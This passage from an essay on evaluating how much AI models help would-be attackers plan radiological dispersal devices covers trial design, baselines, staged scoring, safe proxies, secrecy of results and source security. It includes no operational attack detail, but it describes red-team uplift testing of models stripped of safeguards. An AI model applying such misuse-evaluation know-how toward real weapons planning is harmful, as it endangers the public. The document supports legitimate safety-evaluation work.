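The control group in the trial had a search engine, six hours and at least one relevant course, yet people with the model produced plans with better technical content. This is direct evidence against the first step in the argument for expecting little uplift, which is that a person with a search engine doesn't need a model because the basic knowledge is public. At least some non-experts have difficulty finding and applying public knowledge about radiation, and a model reduces that difficulty.

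The trial's results do not imply that many more attacks would succeed. Another premise of the argument is that obtaining the material is the harder problem, and the trial provides little evidence against this because no participant tried to obtain anything. The trial also did not examine whether the model would encourage more people to attempt an attack.

The result modestly supports the argument that there is more room for uplift with radiological devices than with nuclear explosives. The support is limited because the two tasks were so different, and because the lower uplift for chemical weapons than for radiological ones would not be expected from the argument, since the ingredients of both are in civilian use.

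The trial conflicts less than it appears to with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal uplift in the radiological domain. Google DeepMind's baseline was an expert's summary of the web, while Amazon's participants had to search for themselves. The two companies also tested different models and defined a meaningful effect differently.

We don't know how much uplift the strongest models would provide. If the trial tested Nova 2.0 Lite, it used a model some way behind the leaders. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent on the virology troubleshooting test, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent at about the same time, according to the Hindustan Times. Virology scores may not carry over to radiation science, and novices who took the test with the help of models scored far below the best models working alone, so a more capable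 model may not help its user to the same degree. But as models improve and people learn to use them, the uplift that Gupta and colleagues measured is more likely to underestimate than overestimate what an unrestricted model can now provide.

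## What a radiological assessment would need to measure

Amazon's trial showed that a model can improve a beginner's radiological plan, but it didn't establish how much that improvement adds to the risk of an attack. Measuring that would require a test designed for RDDs from the start. Published guidance on AI evaluation covers most of the choices in designing such a test, but none of it discusses radiological devices in any detail.

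### The published guidance and its gaps

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, lists five ways a language model could help someone produce a weapon. It could outline the production process, troubleshoot technical problems, write code to simulate a step, design parts, or send designs to a manufacturer. He asks whether the model does more than repackage what is already online, whether it can pass on tacit knowledge, and whether blocking the output would be proportionate, legally required and practical. He thinks that a model's outline would add little, because the information is probably in books and on the web, and that restricting it would usually be disproportionate.

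This framework fits RDDs poorly because it concerns production, and the radioactive sources an RDD needs are already in civilian use. Stewart accepts that an assessment should ideally also cover misuse of existing materials, but does not develop the point. The radiological result of the 2026 trial also casts some doubt on his view of outlines, since the comparison group could read the same web pages. But the trial does not show which kind of help made the difference, and it may have been the troubleshooting.

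The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives broader voluntary guidelines for developers. It was a second draft, open for comment until 15 March 2025 (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). The institute asks developers to begin with a threat profile, which identifies who might misuse the model, which tasks they would have to complete, where the model could help, and what harm could follow. The institute added detailed appendices on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, but none on radiological or nuclear weapons.

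Other guidance concerns how to run and report trials. Paskov and colleagues collected nine problems and nine solutions from interviews with researchers, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics and other fields. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard that covers only chemical and biological tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, STREAM's creators found that no developer's report met all its criteria.

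In the table below, the middle column comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, except for the decision rule, which comes from Gupta and colleagues. The right-hand column is inferred from the evidence on RDDs.

| Choice | Published recommendation | Addition for RDDs |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Match the participants to a defined attacker | Separate novices, radiation workers and insiders |
| Baseline | Compare with the tools attackers already have, including other AI models | Keep a second baseline without AI |
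| Stages | Divide the harm into a chain of tasks | Score material access separately, then calculate the whole chain |
| Outcome | Consider health, economic and social harm | Estimate contamination and state the clean-up standard |
| Model | Test with and without safeguards, and with tools | Test long planning tasks as well as single answers |
| Decision rule | Fix the criteria before collecting data | Report absolute and relative uplift, and allow an "inconclusive" result |

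### Actor and baseline

Knowledge about radiation and access to radioactive material do not always go together. A novice usually has neither. A trained radiation worker has the knowledge and may have access. Other insiders, such as employees who do unrelated work at a licensed site, may have some access but little knowledge. Better advice could help this last group most, but a trial that recruits students and tells them to start from nothing measures only how much it helps novices.

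Gupta and colleagues excluded more skilled people partly because they thought including them would inflate the measured uplift. It should not in a randomised comparison, because existing knowledge raises the scores of both groups. Skilled participants would be more likely to lower the average uplift, which researchers can avoid by reporting their results separately. To simulate malicious insiders, researchers can tell some participants to assume they already have the material and compare their results with those of participants who must plan to obtain it.

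The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends measuring participants' skills with a short test instead of relying on self-reports. It also suggests examining the best performers closely, since a few people who benefit greatly can be a serious risk even when the average uplift is modest.

The baseline has become harder to define because search engines now include AI-written answers, so a group with "only the internet" may also be using AI. Anyone can also download a capable open-weight model. Suppose that 20 per cent of novices succeed at some task with a search engine that has no AI features, 35 per cent with the AI tools already available, and 40 per cent with a new model. The new model adds 5 percentage points to what is available, while AI as a whole has added 20. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other examples below.)

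A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the first figure. But if every developer used only that baseline, five successive models could each add 5 points, a total of 25, without any of them reaching a 10-point threshold. A second, fixed baseline would show the cumulative change. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as such a baseline.

People who have the new model should also have everything the comparison group has. In Anthropic's trial on biological weapons, one group had basic internet resources and the other had those plus Claude without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in 2025 that this was the only trial with human participants among seven developers. Each group had only 8 to 10 people.

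### Stages and outcomes

An assessment of RDD risk should give separate scores for obtaining material, doing the technical work and avoiding detection. Researchers should then use those scores to calculate the chance that the whole plan succeeds, instead of asking graders for an overall impression, as the 2026 trial did.

An assessment should calculate each plan's overall chance of success before averaging across plans. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of two stages, and another has a 10 per cent chance at each. The average for each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives an overall chance of 25 per cent. But the first plan succeeds 81 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent, so the true average is 41 per cent. Multiplying the stage averages would also hide that nearly all of the danger comes from the first plan.

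Researchers can also collect some evidence on whether a model would lead more people to attempt an attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists a weapon's perceived difficulty as a barrier to its use, and suggests measuring how a model changes participants' confidence and motivation. The confidence of participants playing attackers is weak evidence of what a real plotter would do. Still, if participants with the model became much more confident while their plans hardly improved, an assessment that scored only the plans would miss a possible cause of additional attempts.

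If an assessment defines success as 100 casualties, graders will mark a plan as a failure even if it would close a district for months. Graders should estimate acute injuries, later cancers and financial losses separately, in broad bands that match the legal and company thresholds. Radiation experts can judge how far contamination might spread, but economists are needed to estimate lost trade. Graders should also state the clean-up standard and how long they assume people will stay away.

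### Model and decision rule

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the model, while testing it with them shows what an ordinary user could get. The difference between the two results measures how much the safeguards help. The result without safeguards matters more for an open-weight model.

An assessment should also give the model the tools that an attacker could give it. An agent, a system that can search, run software and carry out a task over many steps, may provide help that a chatbot cannot. Stewart wrote in 2024 that models could not yet design real-world items, and he treated links to manufacturing services as a future possibility. An assessment that still tested only conversations would miss any help from agents that work on a plan for days. Assessors would also have to record how much the human contributed,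 since a person who only approves an agent's work does not need to learn anything.

Developers often update a model during a trial, so early and late participants use different systems. Among other solutions, Paskov and colleagues list versioned snapshots, which keep the model unchanged for the whole study.

Before they see any data, researchers should set the decision rule, including the main measure, the smallest uplift that matters and the action each result would trigger. Otherwise they could choose whichever measure gives the answer they want, even without meaning to.

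Reports should give both absolute and relative uplift. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found that Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. A factor of 2.5 could mean a rise from 2 to 5 per cent or from 30 to 75 per cent.

A rule also needs an "inconclusive" result, in addition to "uplift" and "no uplift", for trials too small to tell which is true. The 2026 trial lacked this option. Without it, a developer has an incentive to run a small trial, because it could then report "no uplift" if the trial failed to detect any.

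### How to collect the evidence safely

Researchers can learn a good deal from safe proxies, which are harmless tasks that require similar abilities to the dangerous one. For the technical stage, participants could look for mistakes in a fictitious radiation safety plan. For material access, researchers could invent a harmless commodity and a licensing system to control it, then test whether a model helps participants get approval for applications that the rules should exclude. The US AI Safety Institute advises that a proxy should be at least as easy as the real task. Failure on the proxy is then some evidence that a person would fail at the real task, but success does not show that they would succeed at it.

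Proxies can also misrepresent what a model knows. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public information on dangerous bacteria differs from the information on harmless ones, so a model may do better or worse on the real subject than on the proxy. This problem may be smaller for the technical side of RDDs, because ordinary radiation protection already deals with the real hazard. It is probably larger for material access, because an invented licensing system cannot reproduce the weaknesses of a real one.

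One solution is to use proxies for most of the testing and have cleared specialists check a small sample of direct questions. In their biological pilot study, Ackerman and colleagues had 15 experts rate 942 answers and published no model answers that an attacker could copy. The experts scored each answer for accuracy, completeness, and how likely an ordinary user was to accept it. That last rating would also be useful for RDDs, since a wrong answer that a novice believes can make his plan worse.

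The graders should include people who know how civilian radioactive sources are licensed and guarded, such as hospital radiation safety officers and licensing inspectors. The selection criteria in the 2026 trial did not require this knowledge, though some graders may have had it. Technical graders could qualify with a doctorate, weapons expertise or decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor, and operational graders came mainly from terrorism research, the military, intelligence and policing. A grader with reactor experience could easily overestimate how well a hospital protects its sources.

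Some judgments need information that no company should hold. Under the US AI Safety Institute's draft, government agencies would contribute threat profiles and knowledge of past incidents, while developers would contribute their understanding of the model. For RDDs, a developer and outside health physicists could assess the technical stage, and NNSA and the NRC could use sensitive data to assess material access and detection. The agencies could return a broad rating for each stage and explain how certain it is. Outsiders would still have to trust those ratings, but they could check the rest of the assessment.

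### The case for not testing openly

There are good reasons to keep radiological tests quiet besides the risk of drawing attention to the weapon. A trial of attack planning produces expert-graded attack plans that someone then has to protect. The 2026 trial also produced 6,829 conversations with the model across the four weapon types. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the openly available model they tested because it rarely refused their questions, and naming it could have led attackers to it.

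However, an attacker can cheaply try several models, so secrecy about which one is best delays him only a little. That secrecy does much more to keep outsiders from noticing that a test was too small or used the wrong baseline. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, because of commercial or security concerns. Policymakers who hear only that a model "passed" cannot tell a careful assessment from a weak one.

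Developers can resolve most of the conflict by publishing the method and restricting the content. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers can share their general framework, broad categories of attacker and how they chose their experts, but should be careful with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for those scenarios and newly discovered routes to harm. A radiological report could therefore give group sizes and uplift by broad stage, but leave out the plans, the questions and any account of which advice helped.

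A bad result is hardest to handle when the model is open-weight. The developer of a hosted model can fix it before the result is published, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In that case, researchers can reasonably withhold the model's name, perhaps indefinitely, provided they tell its developer and the government.

### Reporting high knowledge uplift with no gain in material access

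Suppose a trial assigns 200 novices to a baseline group and 200 to a group with the model. Graders mark each stage of a plan as a pass or a fail, assuming that the earlier stages succeeded. For simplicity, suppose also that passing one stage does not make a plan more or less likely to pass another. The results are:

| | Baseline group | Group with the model | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
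|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material access | 4% | 4% | 0 points | −4 to +4 points |
| Technical work | 25% | 50% | +25 points | +16 to +34 points |
| Avoiding detection | 50% | 50% | 0 points | −10 to +10 points |
| Whole chain | 0.5% | 1% | +0.5 points | Very uncertain |

Reporting that the model "doubles the chance of a successful attack" would be accurate but far more alarming than the result justifies. Reporting "no uplift in the main bottleneck" would be too reassuring, because only 8 people in each group passed the material stage. The true pass rate at that stage with the model could be nearly 8 per cent instead of 4, and the whole chain would then succeed almost four times as often as at baseline.

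The result also depends on who already has material. If those people resemble the novices in other ways, the model raises their chance of success from 12.5 to 25 per cent. That increase is 25 times the increase for novices who start with nothing. A fair summary would read:

Graders judged novices' written plans, and nobody attempted any stage. With the model, the share of technically sound plans rose from 25 to 50 per cent. The trial found no difference in access to material but could not rule out that the model nearly doubled it. The estimated chance of completing every stage rose from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The increase could be much larger for people who already have material, whom the trial did not test. These results do not apply to nuclear explosives.

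The summary should also give the date, the model version, the state of its safeguards and the tools available to each group. Quoting only the whole-chain estimate would hide the fact that it combines the best-measured stage with the worst-measured one.

### What a null result would need

A trial that finds no significant uplift shows that the model adds little only if the trial could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Suppose the concern is a 10-point increase on a 100-point scale, and scores typically vary by about 20 points (the standard deviation). With one main measure, each group needs about 63 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If researchers correct for testing 20 measures, as in an earlier example, each group needs about 120 people, so it helps to choose one main measure in advance.

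Pass-or-fail scoring requires more participants than finer scoring. Detecting a rise in the pass rate for material access from 4 to 8 per cent would take about 550 people in each group, more than Amazon's trial had across all four weapon types combined. Few developers are likely to run a trial that large. Scoring each material plan on a finer scale would be more practical, as would having specialists assess that stage separately and report the uncertainty.

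The confidence interval is more useful than the significance test. If the observed uplift is 2 points, an interval from −3 to 7 largely rules out a 10-point effect, but an interval from −10 to 14 does not. The significance test would not distinguish these results, because neither is statistically significant. The US AI Safety Institute similarly asks for samples large enough "to rule out concerning effect sizes".

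A large sample does not make up for a trial that fails to bring out what the model can do. Researchers should use good prompts, suitable tools and, where relevant, a version trained not to refuse, and they should give participants time to practise. A null result from a model that refuses most questions is evidence about its safeguards, and a null result from a single afternoon may only mean that participants had too little time. If researchers shorten a task that would take weeks, the institute advises them to reduce its scope as well.

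Better advice must also lead to better scores on the test. One way to check this is to have a health physicist help a third group. If this group scores no better than the baseline group, the task may be too easy or too hard, or the graders may be inconsistent, and the trial cannot be used as evidence that the model is harmless. The institute recommends expert comparison groups, though mainly to put a model's performance in context.

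RAND (2024) reported a null result on biological attack planning and recommended that future studies be more sensitive, with more models, more participants and less unnecessary variation.

### Source security or model safeguards

The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* also suggests that AI will help less with radiological weapons than with chemical and biological ones. This expectation depends on radioactive material staying hard to get. The US AI Safety Institute notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than models do. Neither source directly compares material controls with model safeguards, and there is no public measurement of how much either would reduce radiological attacks.

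The fictitious trial allows a rough comparison between model safeguards and controls on radioactive material. Out of every 1,000 attempts, 5 succeed without the model and 10 with it. If 40 per cent of attackers use the model, the expected number of successes is 7. Perfect safeguards on every available model would reduce that to 5. Halving the chance of obtaining material would reduce it to 3.5, because this also stops some attackers who never use AI. If half of the AI users could switch to a model without safeguards, safeguards on the other models would only reduce the number to 6.

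Securing radioactive sources therefore looks like the better protection against attackers who have no material yet. However, actual improvements may not halve access, and they require thousands of licence holders in many countries to act. GAO recommended stricter checks on buyers of radioactive material, but these have stalled for years. A developer can add safeguards to its own model much faster, and those safeguards may also reduce chemical and biological risks.

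The comparison also changes for insiders. Stricter checks on buyers don't stop someone who already works with a source, but a model that refuses to help could still limit what he does with it. Background investigations, alarms and rules against working alone would address him more directly, but model safeguards are more useful against an insider than against an outsider with no material.

Spending on AI model safety does not necessarily take money from the security of radioactive sources, because developers are responsible for the first, and hospitals and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the second. A developer's tests could also improve source security. If a model repeatedly found the same weakness in a licensing process, the developer could tell the regulator in confidence, and fixing it would protect against anyone trying to exploit it, whether or not they used AI.
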